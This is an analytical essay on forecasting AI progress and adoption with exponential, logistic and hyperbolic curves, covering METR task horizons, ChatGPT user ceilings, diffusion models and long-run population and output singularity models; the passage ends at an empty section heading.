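With a single-step accuracy of p = 99%, the horizon is 69 steps, and with p = 99.5% it is 138. A gain of half a percentage point, which would be barely visible on a single-step benchmark, doubles the length of task the model can do. Sinha and colleagues made this point in *The illusion of diminishing returns* (2025). According to Ge and colleagues' summary, Sinha's team studied how well models execute a long plan they are given, and showed that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length.

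When errors are rare, n₅₀ is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the shape of the horizon's growth depends on how the error rate falls.

| Error rate per step | Rates in four successive years | 50% horizon in steps | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 17, 34, 69, 138 | Exponential |
| Falls by one percentage point a year | 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 17, 23, 34, 69 | Close to hyperbolic |
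| Approaches a floor of 1% | 4%, 2.5%, 1.75%, 1.4% | 17, 27, 39, 50 | Levels off at 69 |

In the middle row, the error rate reaches zero in the fifth year and the horizon becomes infinite. Nobody expects a model to make no mistakes, but the example shows that steady gains in accuracy are enough to make the horizon grow superexponentially, even if AI does not speed up AI research. In the last row, some errors remain whatever developers do, perhaps because instructions are ambiguous, and the horizon follows an S-curve. The same mechanism can therefore produce all three disputed shapes. Early data on the horizon would not distinguish them, but direct measurements of the error rate on single steps might.

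In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this model that replaces steps with minutes of human working time. An AI agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, because its chance of failing is the same in every minute of the task. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, but in METR's data it is about 10% for Opus 4.6.

METR's survey of alternative curves includes a Weibull model, which generalises the half-life model by letting the risk of failure change during a task. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k = 1 gives Ord's constant risk. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this model imply a k of about 0.5, or 0.66 after METR corrects for noise in the task lengths. Both values are below 1, so the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on.

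An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes might produce this pattern. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk of failure, might also produce it, because the long tasks on which a model still succeeds would tend to be easy. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mixture explains at least a large part of the pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The constant-risk model may describe what happens within a task, but it cannot fully explain why success falls with length.

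Error correction matters for forecasts because an agent can lengthen its time horizon by fixing its mistakes as well as by making fewer of them. If an agent corrects 90% of its errors, only a tenth remain, and its horizon is ten times as long as the raw error rate implies. Correcting 95% makes it twenty times as long. So even if the raw error rate could not fall below some minimum, the horizon could keep growing unless the share of errors the agent could correct was also limited to something below 100%.

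Another explanation is that the exponential comes from measuring AI ability in human working time. Each equal increase in a task's difficulty may multiply the hours a person needs by the same factor. If the ability of AI models rises by the same amount every year, the length of the tasks they can complete then grows exponentially, without any compounding in AI progress. The Bayesian re-analysis gives this premise some support. It found that difficulty for AI models was roughly linear in the logarithm of human time, though tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty.

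The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures rest on similar logistic models and cover similar skills. But if steady progress on the ECI can appear as exponential growth in the time horizon, that exponential growth is not evidence of a feedback loop.

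### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Unlike most work, all the tasks in METR's original suite have clear instructions and are marked automatically. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph of software tasks does not measure general intelligence. Applying METR's results to ordinary work requires knowing how far the horizon on such work differs from the benchmark horizon, and whether the two grow at the same rate.

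Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) uses data from two AI companies on how often models succeed at internal tasks. OpenAI published month-by-month success rates for tasks of different lengths in September and extended the data in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's reading, models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the models' tools.

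He compares these with the 80% horizons expected from the models' ECI scores, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figures are measurements, but the expected horizons of roughly six to nine hours are extrapolations, and they exceed anything METR had measured with its earlier suite. METR's chart gives four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 27 times as long as Google's.

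METR had given reasons to expect a large gap. A professional who knows the code and the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors took, and AI models do much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. A tenfold difference in time due to context would explain most of the gap on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained.

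Impossible requests could explain much of the rest, wherever the data still contain them. Opus 4.6, for example, has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people assign were impossible for anyone, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Because its curve is so shallow, it reaches 94% only at a task length of 7 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be ten times shorter even though the model is no worse. This makes the level of an internal horizon hard to interpret. Naam's adjustment matters for this reason, although he says that none of his main conclusions depend on it.

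A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing their shape. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so the delay would be 22 months at a doubling time of 131 days, or 15 months at 89 days. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If this continued, the exponential on METR's graph would be a poor guide to when AI can take over long projects.

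Four months is a short time to establish this. The benchmark trend implies growth by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.6 over that period, and the 80% horizon is the figure most sensitive to changes in how people record failures. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers are likely to give an agent harder requests of the same length once it handles simple ones well. That would hold the measured horizon down even as the agent improved. The company could avoid this problem by testing every new model on the same set of real internal tasks.

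METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite. The early results are closer to Naam's picture than to the old graph. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a normal part of its own staff's work, and that the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks, the horizon on them may keep doubling for some time while the horizon on tasks that need judgement follows a different curve. There are still too few data points to fit that second curve.

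## Adoption of AI by people and firms

The number of people and firms puts an upper limit on adoption, whereas task length has no obvious limit. Adoption can level off far below that limit, at a point that depends on why people adopt. Imitation, differences between adopters and falling prices can each produce an S-shaped rise.

### Imitation, thresholds and falling prices

Imitation is the standard explanation in marketing. Frank Bass's 1969 model of new consumer products assumes that outside influences such as advertising win people over at a rate a, and that contact with existing users does so at a rate b. If p is the share of the market that has adopted, then

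dp/dt = (a + b·p)·(1 − p).

Growth starts slowly because there are few users to imitate, and ends slowly because few people are left to persuade. Without outside influence (a = 0), the equation is the logistic with an early growth rate of b.

Differences between adopters alone can also produce an S-curve, without any imitation. Suppose each farm switches to a new seed once the gain exceeds its own cost of switching. If these costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the gain rises by 1 a year from zero, the share of farms using the seed is 2% in year 6, 16% in year 8, 50% in year 10, 84% in year 12 and 98% in year 14.

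Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States is the classic evidence that profitability matters. He fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each region, with R-squared values of 0.98 or more according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. Differences in profitability explained part of the variation between regions in both the speed of adoption and its ceiling. This comparison is much better evidence about the mechanism than the close fits are. Young (2006) notes in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that Dixon showed in 1980 that the same data are better described by Gompertz curves, which have their inflection point at 37% of the ceiling instead of half.

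Falling prices can produce an exact logistic even if all buyers are alike. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, derive this from a standard model of consumer choice. Buyers divide a budget between a new good x and an established good y so as to maximise

U = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α measures the preference for the new good, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. If the old good's price stays at 1 and the new good's price is P, the best choice satisfies

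x/y = [α/(1 − α)]^σ · P^(−σ).

Now let the price fall exponentially at a rate m, so that P = B·e^(−mt). Substituting this into x/y and writing c for B·(1 − α)/α, the new good's share of units sold is

S(t) = x/(x + y) = 1/(1 + c^σ·e^(−σmt)).

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of σm, the elasticity of substitution times the rate of price decline. The share reaches one half when t = ln(c)/m, so the elasticity affects how abrupt the transition is but not the date of its midpoint. If the price halves every year and σ is 2, the ratio of new to old units quadruples every year, and the share goes from 10% to 90% in 3.2 years. If σ is 1, this takes 6.3 years.

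The new good's share of spending follows a different path from its share of units sold, because each unit gets cheaper. The ratio of spending on the new good to spending on the old one grows at a rate of (σ − 1)·m. When σ is 1, the new good can come to make up almost all units sold while its share of spending stays the same. The same transition can therefore look very different in usage data than in revenue data.

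Under Wright's law, price falls as a power of cumulative production, P = B·X^(−s), and the share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of X (a log-logistic curve). If production grows exponentially, the share is also logistic in time. Narayanan and Pace replace cumulative production with computing power and assume that the quality-adjusted price of AI work falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of roughly 0.1. If compute grows fivefold a year, AI's share of a market would take about 14 years to rise from 10% to 90% when σ is 2, and five to six years when σ is 5. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from scores on one benchmark and the model has not been fitted to adoption data.

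They also get a log-logistic curve when the price of AI work stays constant and the elasticity rises with compute, because better AI is a closer substitute for human work. So even within one economic model, the curve does not show whether AI is getting cheaper or more useful. Similarly, a logistic with a growth rate of 1.4 a year could come from the imitation model with b = 1.4, or from σ = 2 with prices halving every year.

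The distinction matters if the price stops falling. Adoption in the simple price model then stops rising at once, while adoption by imitation continues to rise because existing users are still persuading others.

### What the shape can rule out

The detailed shape of an adoption curve gives some information about its cause. In the revised *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2009) lets people differ in almost any way within each mechanism and asks which features the curve must still have.

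| Mechanism | Pattern of adoption |
|---|---|
| Delay alone | Slows from the start |
| Contagion (imitation through contact) | Cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted |
| Social thresholds (people wait until enough others have adopted) | Can grow faster than exponentially and accelerate past 50%, or stall early |
| Learning from other users' results | Slows at the very start, then may accelerate |
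| Falling price or another outside change | Can follow any rising path |

The limit on contagion follows from the ratio of dp/dt to p·(1 − p), which is constant for a logistic curve. Under contagion, this ratio must fall over time, however much people differ, because the most easily persuaded people adopt first. Young plots two curves that look very similar, one from a Bass model and one from the equation dp/dt = p^1.2·(1 − p). At 1% adoption, the ratio is 1.0 for the Bass curve and 0.4 for the other. As adoption grows, the ratio falls towards 0.75 for the Bass curve but rises towards 1 for the other, which therefore cannot come from contagion.

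This test requires accurate data from the early stages, when counts are often poor, and it requires knowing the size of the population that p refers to. It also assumes that people meet at random, but they influence each other through social networks. Young presents these patterns as a way to judge which explanations are plausible when data on individuals are unavailable, not as proof of any one of them.

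Price-driven adoption is the hardest case because some combination of buyers' thresholds and price changes can produce any rising curve. Young therefore writes in the earlier version that the model has "no predictive power" without more knowledge of both. Price records and surveys of what buyers would pay could supply that knowledge.

The learning model may still explain the adoption of hybrid corn, even though adoption accelerated strongly in the early phases, which seems to contradict the model. Farmers see the results of a new seed only once a year, at harvest, and Young points out that learning in such bursts could produce early acceleration.

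### What the AI series count

OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's weekly users is the most widely quoted measure of AI adoption. The company reported 100 million in November 2023, 500 million in March 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, explains that such counts are based on email addresses, or on browser cookies for people who have not logged in, so someone who uses ChatGPT without an account on both a phone and a laptop is counted twice.

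The main American data on AI use by firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Eight months later it was 22%, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

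Joining the two parts of the Census series overstates growth, because the increase caused by the new question wording is counted as adoption. The proportional growth rate was about 0.5 a year under the old question and has been about 0.3 under the new one, but a line from 3.7% in 2023 to 22% in 2026 gives 0.6.

Surveys of individuals give much higher figures. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, uses a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. It reports that the share using generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 54.6% a year later, and that the share of workers using it for their job rose from 33.3% to 37.4%. Only about a tenth of firms reported using AI at that time. The two results are compatible, because an employee may use a chatbot for emails without the firm counting this as part of production, and because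 the Census figure for firms gives a small shop and a large employer equal weight.

Revenue measures how much customers pay, not how many there are. Companies usually quote a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. If these are year-end figures and growth was steady, the company took in only about $12 billion during 2025.

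OpenAI's revenue run rate was over $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). That continues growth of about 3 times a year. Six weeks later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), a level OpenAI would not have reached until early 2027 at that pace. Either revenue jumped within weeks or the two reports measured different things, so the Axios figure should not be fitted together with the others.

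Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion that August. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. These figures imply that the run rate grew about 14-fold a year over the nineteen months. Growth shows no clear sign of slowing, though that does not rule out a ceiling.

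### Fitting a ceiling to ChatGPT's users

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ceiling by calculating the growth rate between successive counts, plotting it against the average number of users in each interval, and extending the line to zero growth. The rates below are annual and continuously compounded, so a rate of 0.69 means the number of users doubles every year. The last count is dated to mid-September.

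| Interval | Weekly users (millions) | Length in years | Growth rate per year | Midpoint (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to March 2025 | 100 to 500 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 300 |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 650 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 to 1,200 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 1,000 |

With N as the number of users in millions, least squares gives

growth rate = 1.50 − 0.00103·N.

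The fitted line reaches zero growth at about 1.46 billion users. Its R-squared is 0.97, but with only three points, estimating the slope and intercept leaves one degree of freedom. The 95% interval for the slope includes zero, so the data are also consistent with exponential growth that has no ceiling.

The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the last count. If ChatGPT had 1 billion users in September 2026 instead of 1.2 billion (17% fewer), the final growth rate would be 0.24 and the ceiling would be 1.14 billion (22% lower). By contrast, changing the October 2025 count by 50 million in either direction changes the ceiling by little more than 1%.

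A forecaster using this method in October 2025 would have had three counts, and so two growth rates. The line through the two rates gives a ceiling of almost 2 billion users and a forecast of 1.4 billion for September 2026. That forecast is 17% too high, but much closer than the 1.9 billion from extending the latest growth rate unchanged. The logistic correctly predicted that growth would slow, but adding the next count lowered its estimated ceiling by half a billion.

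The counts are not fully comparable either. OpenAI required an account to use ChatGPT until April 2024, so later counts can include visitors who never log in. If the later method would have given 120 million users in 2023, the estimated ceiling rises to 1.57 billion. All four counts are also round numbers from OpenAI's announcements, which it tends to make when it has a milestone to report.

The regression omits intermediate counts, including the 200 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in late August 2024. Adding this count raises the ceiling to 1.74 billion. More importantly, the proportional growth rate rose from about 0.85 a year before that report to 1.56 a year over the following seven months. That rate can never rise in a logistic, and Young proves that the same is true of contagion however much people differ. If the counts are roughly right, imitation at constant rates therefore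 cannot explain ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI repeatedly changed the product during this period, for example by adding web search and a popular image generator, and each change could have attracted people whom existing users had not persuaded.

Even an accurate ceiling would apply only to ChatGPT. People who leave for a competing chatbot lower ChatGPT's count without lowering total AI use. Weekly users also differ from the adopters in the Bass model, who adopt once and never stop. The weekly figure can rise because monthly users start using ChatGPT every week, even if nobody new tries it.

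### Ceilings that are too low

Market researchers noticed decades ago that estimated ceilings tend to lie close to the last observed level of adoption. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5% and the estimated strength of imitation fell by about 10%.

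The same drift appeared in data that Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated from the Bass model itself, so using the wrong curve could not have caused it. The data contained too little information to estimate all the model's parameters. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far adoption still had to go. When they made the model more flexible by adding parameters, the estimates for six innovations drifted more.

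ChatGPT's estimated ceiling moved the other way, from almost 2 billion to 1.46 billion. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a 2002 follow-up, found that estimates can drift in either direction, depending on the skew of the adoption curve. The 1997 result is therefore a reason to distrust the ChatGPT ceiling, but not to raise it by a fixed percentage.

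Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias at earlier stages with 10,000 simulated series of 50 observations each. When a series had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40% of that ceiling, even though the fitting method matched the simulated noise. The bias persisted until a series had covered 30–40% of the curve. Non-linear least squares on the raw values had a somewhat smaller median bias, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Averaging such estimates would give far too high a ceiling, because a few huge values would dominate the mean.

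For years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA) showed solar power levelling off too early, the error that Scott Alexander criticised in solar forecasts. Wagenvoort cites solar projections from energy scenarios more generally that were often too low by a factor of 10 to 20. Solar supplied about 3% of the world's electricity in 2020 and 7% in 2024.

These failures are a reason not to assume an early ceiling, but they are not evidence that fitting S-curves led to that assumption. The IEA's scenarios follow from assumptions about policy and cost, and the agency does not present them as forecasts. Many of the large energy models also assumed that solar would stop getting cheaper. Nearly all major models put the capital cost of a solar plant in 2050 at or above €1 per watt, although the average had already fallen to €0.995 by 2019. Each doubling of cumulative production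 had lowered solar costs by roughly 20–24%. In the price model, a forecaster who wrongly assumes that prices will stop falling will also predict that adoption will stop too early, however well the curve fits past sales.

S-curves have done better in a large recent test. Wagenvoort and co-authors assembled 120 historical series of technologies and used them to forecast from partial data. Adoption typically slowed more gradually than it had accelerated. The best overall description was

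dQ/dt = k·Q·[1 − (Q/L)^β], with β about 2/3,

where Q is the level of adoption, L the ceiling and k the early growth rate. This curve has its inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling and takes longer than a logistic to cover the rest. It explained nearly 95% of the variance across the technologies. Forecasts that combined it with a technology's own data were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell within the stated ranges about as often as they should.

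Putting β = 2/3 into the ChatGPT fit, with the same three growth rates, raises the ceiling from 1.46 to 1.62 billion. The adjustment is reasonable if ChatGPT resembles those 120 technologies. But the researchers kept only series that covered a complete S-curve, and they removed periods of decline, so their results are better evidence of how successful technologies grow than of which new products will succeed. Many of the series also describe whole technologies, whereas ChatGPT is one company's service.

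The forecast for solar power is highly uncertain even though the method is well calibrated. The median for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000. That median is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today and above the level in the IEA's scenario for net-zero emissions. For wind, the same method gives a median of about 5,000 terawatt-hours, below the level in many climate scenarios. Past underestimates of solar growth are therefore no reason to raise the forecast for every new technology.

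### When adoption and capability diverge

Adoption can saturate while AI keeps improving because adoption figures count each user once, regardless of what the system does for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe on Sunday adds as much to the weekly user count as someone who has it write software all day. Better models may keep changing what existing users do long after most willing people have signed up. OpenAI's figures already point in this direction. Its revenue run rate roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026, while its weekly users grew by only 50% in the eleven months to September.

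Some obstacles to adoption have little to do with capability. Firms may lack permission to share their data, staff who know how to use the tools, or a way to check the output. People may have no internet connection or no task they want help with. A more capable model does not automatically remove these obstacles, so a plateau in the number of users would be weak evidence of a plateau in AI capability.

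Conversely, adoption could keep rising for years even if models stopped improving, as prices fell, colleagues copied each other and firms rebuilt their procedures around tools that already exist. Continued growth in the Census series would then reflect firms catching up with existing technology, not further advances in it.

Capability and adoption are most closely linked when many potential users are waiting for the same improvement. For example, Narayanan and Pace cite a Swedish publisher that used machine translation only for genres such as crime and romance, because the quality was not yet good enough for more demanding books. If many publishers have similar standards, a small improvement could make machine translation good enough for several more genres at once, and adoption could jump even though the model had improved steadily.

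For take-off, the relevant adopters are a few AI laboratories. They could hand over most of their research to AI while the number of weekly users hardly changed, and ChatGPT could gain another billion users without speeding up AI research. Mass adoption matters indirectly, because its revenue pays for larger training runs and more experiments.

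## Population and world output, and the hyperbolic curve that predicts a singularity

The human population limits how many people can adopt AI, but for most of history it grew with no visible ceiling of its own. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* that fitted two thousand years of this growth. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion.

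### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola by least squares:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here t is the date in years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%, and the stated uncertainty on the final date was 5.5 years either way. That margin covers errors in the formula's parameters but not the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

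In the formula, the proportional growth rate rises with the number of people. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature, which makes a larger population better at surviving. A logistic, such as the one Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed had fitted to human populations, makes the more usual assumption that each additional member lowers the proportional growth rate because all compete for the same resources.

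| Start of year | Formula, billions | Actual population that year, billions | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

For about thirty years the forecast looked too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the final date.

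The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an account of long-run growth written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The formula predicted growth of only 1.7% in 1968, rising to 2.1% by the end of 1979, but by then actual growth had been falling for eleven years. Population still matched the formula into the 1990s only because earlier growth had put it ahead. Anyone checking the formula against population totals would have noticed the failure at least fourteen years late.

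Falling fertility caused the break. The fertility rate fell from 4.97 children per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. For most of history, better farming had fed more children, who grew up to farm, trade and invent. In the twentieth century, people in one country after another became richer and had fewer children. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Ideas and output kept growing, but extra output no longer led to extra people.

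### Why growth can reach infinity at a finite date

The finite date follows from the equation for hyperbolic growth,

dx/dt = s·x^(1+B), with s and B above zero,

in which the proportional growth rate is s·x^B. Dividing both sides by x^(1+B) and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

x₀^(−B) − x^(−B) = s·B·t,

and solving for x gives

x(t) = (x₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B).

The term in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

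T = 1/(B·s·x₀^B) = 1/(B·g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. As the bracket goes to zero, x goes to infinity. With B = 1 and growth of 1% a year, this takes 100 years. With B = 0.5 it takes 200. Any B above zero leads to a finite date, and only at B = 0, which is exponential growth, does the date disappear.

The formula for T also shows how such a forecast fails. With B at about 1.01, as in the 1960 fit, growth of 2.1% in 1968 would put infinity 47 years away, in 2015. At half that growth rate in 2020, infinity would be 94 years away, in 2114. The equation requires the date to stay fixed while growth speeds up. If the date keeps moving later, growth has stopped responding to size in the way the equation assumes.

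### More people and more ideas

Michael Kremer (1993) gave the hyperbola an economic mechanism. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. If each person has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, doubling the population doubles the number of discoveries, and everyone benefits from each discovery.

A simple version takes three steps. Output is Y = A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Population adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence, as Thomas Malthus argued, so P^(1−α) is proportional to A. A technology gain of 1% therefore supports 1/(1−α)% more people. If technology grows at a rate k·P, population grows at

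k·P/(1 − α),

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Living standards stay flat throughout. Technical progress shows up entirely as a larger population, which is roughly how economic historians describe the world before 1800.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He regressed the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start. For data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

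His evidence from isolated regions bears more directly on the cause. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, and separated Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. These five regions, counting Eurasia and Africa as one, had started with broadly similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have progressed faster. By about 1500, their levels of technology matched this prediction. Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, the Americas had cities and farming, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

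Like Griliches's comparison of corn-growing regions, this is better evidence of a mechanism than one close fit, because it compares places where the supposed cause differed. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to farming, which could have produced much of the same ranking. Modern countries don't offer an equivalent test, because a small country can use inventions made in a large one.

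### Hanson's growth modes

A growth rate can also rise in steps. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as three exponentials, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. An earlier version, Hanson (1998, revised May 2000), details the fit, which uses 54 estimates of world product over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long.

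| Mode | Doubling time | Date it came to dominate | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The exponential model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The exponential model has several more parameters, but they probably don't explain so large a gap. A bigger concern is that many of the 54 data points share an assumption, so they aren't independent. De Long had no direct record of ancient incomes, so he calculated them from population growth, using a relationship observed between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War.

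Hanson's fit also predicted faster growth than has occurred. When two modes contribute equally, his formula gives a growth rate halfway between theirs. For 2020 that is about 5.5% a year, or a doubling in 12.5 years. According to Roodman, world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of 3.6% a year. Growth has not approached the 11% a year that a doubling time of 6.3 years implies.

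Exponential modes do not rule out another acceleration. The doubling time halved between seven and eight times at each transition. If it did so again, the next mode would double the economy every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated the date by assuming that the industrial mode would go through as many doublings as an earlier mode had. In his preferred fit, this put the transition in 1976 or 1996, but no such transition occurred. The sample is two economic transitions and one comparison with the growth of animal brains, which he admits is not obviously growth in world product. In the December 2000 version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

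### Roodman's stochastic hyperbola

Both Kremer and Hanson fitted smooth curves and treated the differences from the data as errors. In history, though, a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts such shocks inside the growth process:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW.

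Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The first term is hyperbolic growth. The second is a gain or loss at a rate δ that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. The last adds a random shock at every instant, where dW is the random increment and σ sets its strength. Because of these shocks, growth can take off thousands of years apart in two histories with the same starting point and parameters.

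His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, starting with an output of $1.6 billion, from 4 million people living on $400 a year each. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is correct, so it is little guide to what will actually happen.

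The same model gives results for other series that should lower confidence in it. For population alone, the median date of the singularity is 2175. For output per person, the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Roodman had warned that the model suits total output best, because output per person depends on both total output and population and does not simply reproduce itself.

#### The slowdown since about 1970

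The model has no separate term for the recent slowdown. It treats growth below the curve as a run of bad luck, and it starts its forecast from the level of output in 2019, not that year's growth rate. For B = 0.55 and a date 28 years away, the formula for T gives growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The actual rate was 3.6%, so the median forecast begins with a sudden jump in growth. Starting from the actual rate would put infinite output in about 2069, and each further year of growth at that rate would delay it by another year.

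Roodman also used only one observation per decade after 1950, because annual data may contain short business cycles, which would make growth look less responsive to size than it is in the long run. The reason is sensible, but the choice also gives less weight to the years that fit worst. In a version of the series that goes back a million years, it moves the median predicted date of the singularity from 2060 to 2041.

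His own tests show that random variation around one long trend is a poor explanation for either the industrial revolution or the slowdown. In an expanding-window test, he checked where each new observation fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the observations' percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 were low.

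He nonetheless thinks the slowdown may be temporary. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because their designers assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Population growth does not easily explain the steady growth seen in the United States, where it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept rising at a steady pace. This is a reason not to treat constant growth as a law, but a weaker reason to expect acceleration, since growth in the richest economies has been steady for two centuries even without a simple theory to explain it.

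Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as output rises, such as the supply of usable energy. He does not expect output to become infinite. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources. Growth accelerated as before, then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output could rise or fall sharply.

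### Smooth acceleration or a single step

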